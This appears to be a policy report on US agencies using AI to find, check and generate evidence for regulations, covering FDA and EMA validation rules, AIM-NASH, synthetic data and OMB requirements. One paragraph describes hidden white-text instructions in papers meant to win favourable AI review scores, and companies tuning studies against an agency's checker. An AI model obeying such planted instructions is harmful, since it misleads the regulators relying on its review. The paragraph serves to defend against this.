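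Research suggests that LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared the answers of hundreds of models and found substantial agreement between pairs of models even on questions both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The overlap was greater between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the 60% in the example, but they suggest that having different developers is weak evidence that two models err independently.

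Taking a vote among several models doesn't necessarily correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so an agency could learn more by having people look into the models' disagreements than by relying on the vote.

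The second AI also shouldn't see the first one's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt a mistake from outside if it resembles one the model would make itself. An LLM checking a summary by a similar LLM may therefore be least likely to catch the mistakes that both tend to make.

Changing the method may help more than changing the model. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no correlation between the numerical errors that Skepthical and Claude Code detected, although both tools use the same Claude model for some or all of their work. Skepthical missed 20% of these errors and Claude Code missed 9%, so together they would have missed about 2%. Their detection of citation errors was also nearly independent, but each missed so many that about 40% would still have escaped both. These figures are rough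 because they come from 45 errors of each type.

An agency needs more than an AI checker that is independent of other AIs. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, agents from two companies departed from human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey answers into one scale. If EPA had used those two agents to check each other, their agreement would have hidden a choice that many human experts would have made differently.

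### What would cheap checking change?

The best argument for AI checkers is that they could let agencies routinely recheck the studies they cite, which agencies have rarely done. One such checker, Skepthical, takes about 24 minutes and costs about $2.41 per paper. If a rule cited 300 studies, EPA could check them all for about $720.

Most of the cost would be staff time. Skepthical produced 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. At that rate, 300 papers would produce about 2,100 complaints. If each took ten minutes to look into, one person would need 350 hours, or about nine weeks of work. That is manageable for a major rule, and EPA could reduce the work by starting with the pivotal studies. Skepthical wouldn't replace a reanalysis like that of the Six Cities study, because it checks the paper and not the underlying data.

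Ascher's principle favours this use of AI. An official can usually confirm a reported error quickly by looking at the relevant line of code or table. Verifying an AI's claim that a study contains no errors takes much more work, because someone would have to check the whole study. An agency should therefore use AI to find problems, and should not treat a clean report as a reason to skip a human check that it would otherwise have done.

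Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough thought, makes it hard for people to check an AI's work properly. Ascher worries that officials will approve an LLM's work without really reading it, and wants agencies to generate no more AI text than their staff have time to review. In the team experiment, researchers with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those without it. This gives the worry some support, though they may have lost time talking to ChatGPT rather than trusted it too much. Reviewers of Consult's answers spent a median of 19 seconds on each, which may be enough for a short response but not for a technical objection. An agency could ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and occasionally give them an AI report with a known mistake to see whether they notice.

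People who want a study to pass can also tailor it to the AI that will check it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference contained hidden instructions to give them favourable scores. A solvent manufacturer could put similar instructions in a study it submits to EPA, in white text on a white page. Agencies can remove invisible text fairly easily. It would be harder to stop a company from running the agency's checker on its own study and revising the report until the checker flags no more problems. Some of those revisions would correct real errors, but others might only make them harder to detect. EPA could keep its exact software and instructions secret, but then outsiders couldn't judge how good the check was. It could instead publish them and have human experts examine a random selection of the studies that passed, since a company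 can't test its report in advance on reviewers it doesn't know.

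## When do regulators accept evidence that an AI system generated?

Medicines regulators have the most developed rules for AI-generated evidence. They accept it for a defined use, after the system has been tested on data it was not trained on. Between 2016 and early 2025, the FDA handled more than 500 drug and biological product submissions with AI components.

These rules govern decisions about products, such as whether a company may sell a drug. They don't apply to rulemaking, so EPA would not have to follow them if it used an AI prediction to set the solvent limit, though it could still use most of the method.

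### FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover AI that helps to discover drugs or that only saves office work, such as drafting an application. Its aim is to establish a model's "credibility", which means trust, based on evidence, in how the model performs in one context of use. A company would take seven steps:

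1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Write a plan for establishing its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk assessment determines how much work the later steps involve. It combines the model's influence, which is how much its output counts compared with the other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. FDA judges the consequence without regard to how the company uses the model, so a company that wants to lower the risk usually has to reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence.

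FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk patients who can be sent home. The decision would depend on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's influence, the consequence of an error and the overall risk are all high. In the other, an AI-based camera system checks whether every vial of an injected drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the factory also measures a sample from each batch by other means, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

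FDA expects stricter performance targets for a high-risk model and may ask for full details of its design and training data. It may ask for very little about some low-risk models. The draft sets no pass mark, but it encourages the company to discuss its plan with FDA before carrying it out, which makes it harder to loosen a target after seeing the results.

The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, and could come from a different clinical trial or health system. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together, since people can overlook a model's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. If the model falls short, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, collect more training data, introduce safeguards, change the model or abandon the planned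 use.

If EPA replaced the rat study with an AI prediction, both influence and consequence would be high. If it used the prediction only to decide which chemicals to test first, the influence would be much lower, but if the model misclassified a dangerous chemical as harmless, EPA might not test it for years.

The draft does not require anyone outside the company to test the model. FDA's reviewers do much of the outside checking, as they do for new laboratory methods. They can reject the evidence, but they depend heavily on data that the company chose.

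### Is the guidance final?

In July 2026 Drug Discovery News still listed the guidance as a draft awaiting finalisation. That month, FDA's drug centre added AI to the subjects it planned to issue guidance on that year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. By then, several officials behind FDA's AI work had left, including its commissioner and its chief AI officer. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, as saying it was unclear who now led the agency-wide effort. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

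FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, have agreed on ten principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) keeps the core of FDA's draft: a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, and tests of the complete system, including the people who use it. It also calls for scheduled monitoring after a system enters use. Each principle is only a sentence or two long. They set no performance thresholds and don't require an independent tester, so whoever reviews an application still has to make the hard judgements. The principles should, however, make it easier for a company to prepare one set of evidence for both agencies.

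### AIM-NASH, a tool that two regulators accepted

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. To test a drug, researchers take small samples of patients' livers before and after treatment. Pathologists score each sample for fat, inflammation, scarring and "ballooning" (swelling of liver cells). They often disagree on the scores, which can hide a drug's effect or make a weak drug look useful.

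AIM-NASH is software that scores digital images of these samples. Its developer, PathAI (2025), now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist. EMA's medicines committee qualified it in February 2025, and FDA (2025) qualified it in December. It was the first AI tool that either agency had qualified for drug development. Qualification means that a regulator will accept the tool's results as scientifically valid within the agreed use, so each drug company doesn't have to prove their validity again. PathAI says it first met with FDA about the tool in January 2020, nearly six years before FDA qualified it.

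EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the validation in unusual detail. PathAI trained the software on more than 100,000 annotations that pathologists had made on samples from completed trials. It then tested the software on samples from another trial, and later from two more. Once the software met targets set in advance, PathAI locked it against further changes and began the main validation.

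That study used 1,501 samples from three completed trials. Pairs of expert pathologists agreed on reference scores, with a third expert to break ties. Eight pathologists then scored samples without the software, and six scored them with its help. The second and third columns below show how well each group agreed with the reference scores, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), with partial credit for near misses. The last two columns come from a separate study, in which three sites scanned the same 150 cases.

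| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Pathologist alone | AIM-NASH gave the same score across sites | Two pathologists gave the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 91% | 56% |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 87% | 62% |

The software clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most, but made almost no difference to accuracy on fat and scarring. Part of the gain may be due to differences between the two groups of readers, which were not the same size and may have differed in skill. AIM-NASH was also much more consistent than people. It returned identical scores when given the same images five times, and most of its inconsistency came from differences in scanning.

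EMA questioned whether individual pathologists were the right comparison, because many trials already combine the scores of three. When PathAI compared the assisted readings with combined scores from three unassisted pathologists, the assisted readings agreed slightly less well with the reference, but the difference was within the margin the study allowed. EMA nevertheless announced that the tool reduces variability compared with the three-pathologist standard. FDA made a more modest claim, that the assisted readings were similar to those of individual pathologists.

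One part of the validation missed its target. AIM-NASH can colour the areas where it detects each feature, and three pathologists judged whether the colouring was right. For ballooning, the success rate was 87%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 83%, and PathAI had needed it to be at least 85%. One pathologist had classed a group of cells as ballooned when the other two and the software had not. EMA acknowledged that the study had formally failed but accepted the tool because a pathologist would also look at the slide. That was probably reasonable, given how much experts disagree about ballooning, but it shows that a target set in advance does not bind the regulator.

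AIM-NASH also depends on expert opinion, since it learned from pathologists and PathAI tested it against other pathologists. The study therefore shows that the software can make pathologists' scoring more consistent. Only long-term follow-up of patients could show whether those scores predict liver failure or death.

### What may AIM-NASH be used for?

EMA allows drug developers to use AIM-NASH in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials, to decide who can enrol and to measure whether the drug worked. A single pathologist must review its output and accept or reject each score. Developers must scan the samples with an Aperio AT2 scanner. All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation.

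The validation included few mild cases. Only 0.9% of the samples (about a dozen) had no scarring, and 0.8% had no inflammation. PathAI pointed out that trials mostly enrol sicker patients. But trials also use the tool to screen people who may have mild disease, and a drug that works well should move patients into the categories with the least evidence about the tool. PathAI has promised to collect more mild cases and monitor the results.

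Human review is also a weaker check than it sounds. Under the workflow that EMA accepted, a pathologist who differs from AIM-NASH by one point still signs off its score, while a difference of two points sends the sample to a second pathologist. Ballooning is scored from 0 to 2, so it gets a second opinion only if either the pathologist or the software gives 0 and the other gives 2. Letting each pathologist adjust scores freely would bring back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove, but a one-point change in scarring can determine whether a patient counts as having improved. In FDA's terms, the model's influence is therefore quite high, even though a person is formally responsible for every score. EMA advises companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when the software's scores replace the pathologists' scores for the rejected samples.

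### Could AI predict toxicity or pollution for a rule?

Regulations on chemicals or air pollution need different evidence, and no agency has put an AI tool that produces such evidence through a process quite like this one. Machine-learning predictions of toxicity come closest, because scientists can compare them with results from decades of animal tests.

Bishop, Mansouri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of in silico model predictions for mammalian acute oral toxicity*, tested CATMoS, which combines the predictions of many models to estimate the single dose that would kill half of a group of rats. EPA uses this dose to put pesticides into categories for warning labels. The study covered 177 pesticides. For the 165 with a lethal dose of at least 500 milligrams per kilogram, CATMoS chose the same category as the animal test 88% of the time.

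That result supports using CATMoS to confirm that a pesticide is not very poisonous in a single dose. It is much weaker evidence about highly poisonous pesticides, because only 12 of the 177 were in that group. It would also be of little use for the solvent limit, which concerns liver damage over a lifetime, not death from a single dose. A prediction for the solvent would need its own validation against long-term studies of similar chemicals, and there are far fewer of those than single-dose studies. Even then, EPA would have to confirm that the solvent was inside the model's applicability domain.

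Major research already uses AI estimates of pollution exposure. Air monitors are expensive, and many people live far from one. A model can learn how monitor readings relate to satellite images, weather, roads and land use, and then estimate pollution in places without a monitor. *An ensemble-based model of PM2.5 concentration across the contiguous United States with high spatiotemporal resolution* (Di, Amini and colleagues, 2019) combined three machine-learning methods to estimate the concentration of fine particles in every square kilometre of the mainland United States on every day from 2000 to 2015. The model accounted for 86% of the variation in daily measurements left out of its training.

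This is a large improvement on the six pollution levels in the Six Cities study. But the model can be tested only where there are monitors, which are more common in cities, so the 86% figure may be too high for remote areas. The model also performed well only up to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre, and wildfire smoke can greatly exceed that level.

The estimates can also mislead researchers who use them to study disease. If the model uses road density to estimate particles, its errors may correlate with other things that come with roads, such as noise. The study could then attribute harm caused by noise to particles, even if the model predicted the monitor readings well. A regulator should therefore ask whether the health result holds when researchers use monitor readings alone, or a second exposure model with different inputs.

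### Synthetic records and simulated people

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Software learns the patterns in a confidential dataset and generates fictitious patients with similar patterns. A university that could not publish the Six Cities records might publish a synthetic version instead.

Synthetic data can stand in for real data on the patterns that the software has captured. Azizi, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?*, repeated a published analysis of a colon cancer trial on synthetic patients and reached the same conclusions. But this was only one trial, and the method may fail for a rare group. If the real solvent data include only 12 infants, the software has too little to learn from and may generate infants who react like small adults.

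Synthetic data does not guarantee privacy. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) found that synthetic data did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older ways of anonymising records. Synthetic records close enough to the originals to preserve unusual cases may also reveal whose cases they were.

The US Census Bureau found a sensible partial solution to this problem. It gave researchers synthetic versions of some confidential survey data to develop their analysis, then ran the same code on the real data. An agency could do this with a health study. Outsiders could freely explore the synthetic data, but the figure used in the rule would come from real people's data.

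Simulating survey respondents is more tempting, because real surveys are slow and expensive. To estimate the benefits of the solvent limit, EPA might want to know how much more households would pay for cleaner water. It could give an LLM thousands of invented identities, with ages, incomes and political views, and have it answer the survey as each one.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer questions from a major US election survey as simulated people. The average answers were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed from those in the real survey. Small changes in the prompt's wording also altered the results. An agency using a simulated survey might get the average household's answer about right and still misjudge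 how many poor households would object to a higher water bill.

Simulated respondents are more accurate when each is based on a real person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave an LLM the transcripts. The LLM then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. It was less accurate on their choices in economic games, which may be closer to a question about money. Current LLMs would probably improve on both studies. But the approach that worked best needed a thousand long interviews, so it extends a survey of real people rather than replacing one. Simulated respondents are already useful for testing a draft questionnaire, where mistakes matter little because real people will answer the final version.

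### Has the model already seen the answers?

All of these tests can mislead if information from the test data reaches the model during training, a problem called data leakage. Leakage is very common. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiled reviews that had found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors in studies that predicted civil wars, complex machine-learning models no longer did much better than old statistical ones.

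Suppose a developer tests a toxicity model on 100 chemicals, but 40 of them are near-copies of chemicals in the training data, such as different salts of the same compound. The model gets 38 of those 40 right and 36 of the other 60. Its overall accuracy is 74%, but the best estimate of its accuracy on new chemicals is 60%. This can happen without any cheating, because randomly splitting the data can easily put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

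Developers can keep related samples from appearing in both the training and test data by holding out whole groups of the kind the model will face in use. PathAI tested AIM-NASH on samples from trials separate from those used in training. A random split could have put one patient's first biopsy in the training data and the second in the test data. For an exposure model, developers can hold out whole regions.

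Leakage is harder to rule out with an LLM because developers rarely publish the training data. An LLM that reproduces the results of a well-known opinion survey may have been trained on them. A fair test would use an unpublished survey. In its draft, FDA asks companies to explain how they kept the training and test data independent and to justify any overlap, but a company that builds on someone else's LLM may not know whether the data overlap.

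### What happens when the model changes?

A validation result applies to the version tested. Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt at different times over three months and got significantly different results. If an agency had validated ChatGPT at the start of that period and used it to run a survey at the end, the validation would have been out of date.

Locking the model, as PathAI did, solves this problem, but a locked model cannot adapt if laboratories change how they stain samples, so its accuracy may fall even though its code stays the same. It also cannot benefit from better training data. EMA encourages PathAI to improve AIM-NASH, but major changes might require a new qualification, and EMA has no procedure for approving minor ones. Each drug company that uses a changed version would have to document the changes in its own application.

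FDA has a more practical arrangement for medical devices. Fox reports in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* that developers can submit a plan for future changes to an AI model and then make those changes without a new application. For drugs, the draft guidance asks companies to monitor performance, state in advance what would trigger a new test, and repeat parts of the validation after a significant change.

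An agency that rents an LLM from a vendor has less control over the model. It should at least record the exact version and keep a fixed set of test questions to rerun before each use. If the vendor withdraws the version used for a published rule, outsiders may never be able to reproduce the result, so the agency should also save every output it relied on.

### Simulated data cannot confirm their own assumptions

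Simulated data reflect only the real records or assumptions used to make them. Suppose a programmer assumes that a solvent doubles the risk of liver disease and generates records for 10,000 imaginary people on that basis. An analyst who studies those records will find that the solvent doubles the risk. This can show that the analyst's method works, but it provides no evidence about the solvent's real effect.

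The same mistake is harder to spot when the simulation starts from real data. Say researchers examine 100 people who drank contaminated water and find liver disease in 10. By a standard approximation, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 16%. They then train software on the data from these 100 people and use it to generate 10,000 synthetic people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The same formula now gives a range of 9.4% to 10.6%. The estimate looks ten times as precise, but the researchers have examined nobody else, and the true rate could still be 15%.

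Simulated survey respondents have this problem too. An LLM that has learned from past surveys that people on low incomes oppose higher water bills will simulate low-income respondents who oppose them. If people's views have changed, or if this limit would be unusually popular, asking 50,000 simulated people instead of 500 will not reveal it. An agency that uses synthetic records or respondents should therefore calculate its margins of error from the number of real people whose data was used to generate them.

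## Which requirements apply when an agency uses AI to build the case for a rule?

An agency has to meet the usual requirements for evidence whether a person or an AI system prepared it. But most of those requirements are older than LLMs, so it is often unclear what an agency must test, keep or disclose when it uses one.

### What are agencies doing?

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica, which reviewed department records and interviewed six employees, reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation itself.

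The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the idea. According to notes of the meeting, he said the rules did not need to be very good, only "good enough."

This is still only a reported plan. ProPublica mentions one actual use, an unpublished aviation rule that the department drafted with AI, according to an employee briefed on it. The department did not respond to a request for comment. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

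The best-documented tool is SweetREX, software for finding regulations to repeal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. An advocacy group later obtained the instructions and slides through freedom-of-information requests (HUD, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, 2026).

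SweetREX reviews an agency's regulations section by section and recommends deleting any section it finds is not required by statute. Staff can disagree, but the instructions treat deletion as "the default case". An employee must write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section against the software's advice, but only one to justify deleting a section against its advice. Other parts of the system draft the proposed rule, sort the public comments and draft the final rule. In its slides, DOGE claims a 93% saving in time and promises that agency staff will still "make all the decisions".

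One criterion for deleting a regulation is that its costs "appear to outweigh public benefits". EPA would need health studies, a risk model and an economic analysis to decide whether the solvent limit meets this criterion. SweetREX's instructions describe the criterion as a "high-level policy consideration" and don't require reviewers to provide any such evidence.

It is unclear whether HUD ever repealed a rule because of SweetREX. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that HUD did not answer questions about the tool and that HUD's public list of AI uses doesn't include it. The Center for Progressive Reform's commentary *FAR from the APA* relays others' reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used SweetREX to write all of its deregulatory rules, which would be a much more important use.

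Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. There were 3,611 uses across the government in 2025, and agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Nearly half of those 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including summaries of clinical data and a voice bot for call centres (Government Executive, 2026).

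The inventories contain little information about rulemaking. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can report their uses of ordinary commercial products in a consolidated form. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) confirms that staff of the US International Trade Commission use Microsoft's Copilot for "first drafts of documents", but it doesn't specify which documents. DOT (2026) lists its consolidated uses for a period that ended in mid-November 2025, before the Gemini demonstration. Under an earlier OMB memorandum, DOT (2024) also planned to set criteria for leaving some uses out of its public inventory, including "exploratory, experimental, and unvalidated" ones, although the public has more reason to know about an unvalidated tool than about a well-tested one.

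### Is an AI-written summary influential information?

Suppose EPA gives an LLM 190 studies of the solvent, and the LLM writes a summary that EPA edits and publishes with its proposed limit. OMB's 2002 guidelines define influential information by its likely effect on policy, so it makes no difference who or what wrote it. A summary of the evidence for a national drinking-water limit would almost certainly be influential. Because it evaluates a body of evidence, it could also count as a highly influential scientific assessment, which would require stricter peer review.

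EPA could still avoid the stricter tests by leaving some material unpublished, because the guidelines cover only information that an agency disseminates. The guidelines don't apply to the summary if officials read it but never publish it, even if it was the reason they started from the rat study rather than another one. They also don't apply to an unpublished list of the abstracts that the LLM rejected.

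EPA could also point to the test in the 2019 memorandum, which is whether the agency would find it difficult to reach the same decision without the information. EPA might argue that its toxicologists had read the rat study themselves and would have chosen the same limit anyway. That would be a fair argument about the rat study, but not about studies that nobody at EPA read because the LLM had left them out.

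### Can anyone reproduce it?

Influential results must be "capable of being substantially reproduced", within an acceptable margin. An LLM may word its summary differently each time, but this doesn't matter if the findings and numbers stay the same.

Suppose, however, that one run in 20 misreads the rat study's harmless dose as 10 milligrams instead of 1, which raises the limit from 70 micrograms per litre to 700. If EPA had published the wrong limit, an outsider who reran the model once would have a 95% chance of getting a different answer and noticing the problem. But if the model misread the table the same way every time, each rerun would produce the same wrong limit and appear to confirm it.

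Checking the summary against the studies is therefore a better test than running the model again, and it still works after the vendor retires the model. A toxicologist can open the paper and find the dose. Such checks are practical for the few numbers that determine the limit, but not for the screening step, where outsiders would depend on the agency's records.

| Record | What an outsider could do with it |
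|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and date | Rerun the work while the model is still available |
| Full instructions, including any built into the tool | See whether the wording favoured one answer |
| Every study and abstract supplied, including rejected ones | Look for relevant studies that the LLM missed |
| Every output, including discarded ones | See whether staff chose the most convenient of several answers |
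| Staff edits, with reasons | Tell human judgements from the software's |
| Results of tests on similar material | Judge how far to trust the parts that nobody rechecked |

Agencies may be most reluctant to keep the discarded outputs, but these matter because an LLM is so easy to rerun. If one run in 20 gives a harmless dose of 10 milligrams, an official who wanted a looser limit would have a 64% chance of getting that answer at least once in 20 runs. If the agency then published only that run, it would look like an honest result.

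No rule clearly requires an agency to keep all six. The 2019 memorandum requires agencies to disclose the methods, algorithms, parameters and assumptions behind results from machine learning, which would probably cover the model version and the instructions. The Administrative Conference advises that the rulemaking record should include whatever responsible officials "considered", which would cover an output they had read and weighed. It is less clear that this would cover the prompt. An agency would probably argue that discarded drafts are internal deliberations.

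### Does the source-code rule reach a vendor's model?

Executive Order 14303 requires agencies to publish the source code of models they used to produce influential scientific information, if they possess the code. An agency that rents Gemini sends text to Google's computers and gets text back. It never possesses the model, so this requirement almost certainly doesn't apply.

But the agency does have whatever its own staff or contractors built around the model. In SweetREX's case this includes more than 8,000 words of instructions, according to the slides. These instructions may affect the result more than the choice of model does, and anyone who had them could try them on another LLM. In the released copy, two slides about the instructions are marked "Exemption 5", the part of the freedom-of-information law that protects internal deliberations. Under the executive order, staff need the agency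 head's written permission to withhold a scientific model on that ground. It is unclear whether instructions like these count as part of a model, or whether an agency would accept that SweetREX's legal and economic judgements are scientific.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, also requires agencies to share actively used, custom-built AI code with the rest of the government and, where practicable, to publish it. The exceptions include code that a contract prevents the agency from sharing, so whether an agency must share a tool's code may depend on what it agreed to when it bought the tool.

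### Do peer reviewers have to examine the tool?

OMB's Peer Review Bulletin requires review of the scientific information that an agency publishes. For the solvent, reviewers would receive the summary, but nothing in the Bulletin clearly requires EPA to tell them that an LLM wrote it. They might spot a wrong dose or a doubtful conclusion but would be less likely to notice a missing study, unless one of them already knew of it. If they approved the summary, EPA could presume that it was objective.

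The 2019 memorandum goes further by requiring separate peer review of complex models behind economically significant rules. This requirement would probably apply if an AI system predicted the solvent's toxicity. OMB was probably not thinking of software that summarises papers when it wrote the memorandum.

The Toxic Substances Control Act may give challengers a better argument. When EPA restricts an industrial chemical under the Act, it must consider the extent of independent verification or peer review of the information or "methods" it used. An LLM that chose and summarised the studies is arguably a method. EPA would only have to consider how far anyone had checked the LLM, but a court could review whether EPA had considered this. The drinking-water statute has no equivalent wording, so the argument would not help someone challenging the solvent limit under that law.

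### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

M-25-21 covers the AI tool itself and applies to nearly all executive agencies. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or human health and safety.

A drinking-water limit has a binding effect on health, so AI used in setting one is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the limit. If EPA replaced the rat study with an AI prediction, the prediction would clearly be a principal basis. If an LLM only found and summarised the rat study, EPA could say that the basis was the study. Having an employee approve the output wouldn't be enough to avoid the label, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

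OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. Rulemaking isn't among them, although the list includes the "safety" and "use of hazardous chemicals", which could describe the solvent limit. If EPA thought a listed use was not high-impact, it would have to document its reasons and publish a summary. The agency decides for itself whether a use outside the list meets the definition of high-impact. The memorandum also excludes AI used for basic or applied research, and an agency might argue that reviewing the scientific literature is applied research.

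When the duties apply, an agency must test the AI before using it, under conditions that reflect the real task. If it can't see the vendor's code or data, it must test the AI another way, for example by sending questions and examining the answers. Lack of access, a common excuse for not testing a rented model, is therefore no longer a valid one. The agency can also give its test data to the vendor and receive the results. This is a weaker check because the vendor is evaluating its own product and has seen the questions.

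The agency must also write an impact assessment, and someone who took no part in developing the AI must review the assessment. The reviewer works for the same agency, like the assurer under Britain's Aqua Book, and can raise concerns but cannot stop the project. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments. The agency must then monitor the AI's performance, train the people who use it, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements.

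Small pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a company or a town with contaminated wells couldn't sue EPA for skipping the test.

EPA may therefore not have to test AI software that it uses to summarize the solvent studies. The information-quality rules cover the summary but don't clearly require such a test, and M-25-21's testing requirements probably don't cover this software. In M-25-21, OMB reminds agencies to follow its information-quality standards where they apply, and cites the 2019 memorandum, but doesn't explain how to apply the standards to AI.

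### The Transportation Department's own policy

The Department of Transportation (DOT), which wants to draft rules with Gemini, now has a written policy on AI. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is dated 26 August 2026, but its text gives the effective date as "July XX, 2026".

DOT's policy is stricter than OMB's memorandum in one respect. If staff use AI for "a final DOT action document", a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results, even if the use isn't high-impact. A final rule presumably counts as such a document, but it is unclear whether a proposed rule does, and that is where the public first sees the evidence. The policy also doesn't define "validate", and the employee can be the same person who wrote the prompt.

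In staff disputes over matters such as discipline or discrimination complaints, the policy requires the department's lawyers to ensure that nobody treats AI output as an independent factual finding. It has no similar warning about the facts behind a safety regulation.

Its rule on records is the most worrying part. The department will keep prompts and outputs from generative AI for seven days and then automatically destroy them. Staff must first move any official records, which can include AI-generated material, to an approved archive. But they have to recognise within a week that a prompt may matter to a lawsuit two years later. Even on Zerzan's 30-day schedule, the software would delete an unsaved prompt for the first draft about three weeks before the finished draft reached the White House.

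Components of the department can ask for a waiver if they have "a compelling business reason". The chief AI officer must audit the policy every year and monitor the accuracy and objectivity of AI systems. The department promises to follow its information-quality standards, but it doesn't promise to tell readers of a proposed rule that AI helped to write it. The policy does mention rules for labelling AI material, which officials are to enforce "to the greatest extent practicable".

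### How would a challenger find out?

A challenger has to know that an agency used AI before arguing in court that the agency misused it. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks challengers often won't be able to find out. According to the abstract of her forthcoming article, in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and nobody can reliably detect AI-written text.

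The "presumption of regularity" makes this harder. Courts presume that officials have done their work properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't, so suspicion alone is unlikely to get a challenger access to an agency's internal files. Dooling argues that this might have been acceptable when people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI undermines it completely.

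The publicly known cases so far support her. The lawyers in *Hennepin County v. HHS* suspected AI because some of the cited articles appeared not to exist. Freedom-of-information requests revealed SweetREX's instructions. According to Government Executive, only a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether grants were related to diversity programmes. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network, an advocacy group, sued the Education Department to learn how far it had used AI in rulemaking.

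Slips like invented references will mostly expose careless agencies. A more careful agency could use software to confirm that every reference exists. That would remove the warning sign but wouldn't correct a misread dose or find a missing study.

### Is it enough to review the final reasons?

Some lawyers doubt that courts need to know whether an agency used AI. *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, by Jones and Ünel, points out that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to use computers to gather evidence or even to recommend a policy. The Act requires a reasoned final rule that fits the evidence and answers significant comments. A court probably won't ask how the agency wrote a rule that meets these requirements, but it will strike down a rule that ignores important evidence, whether a person or an LLM made the mistake.

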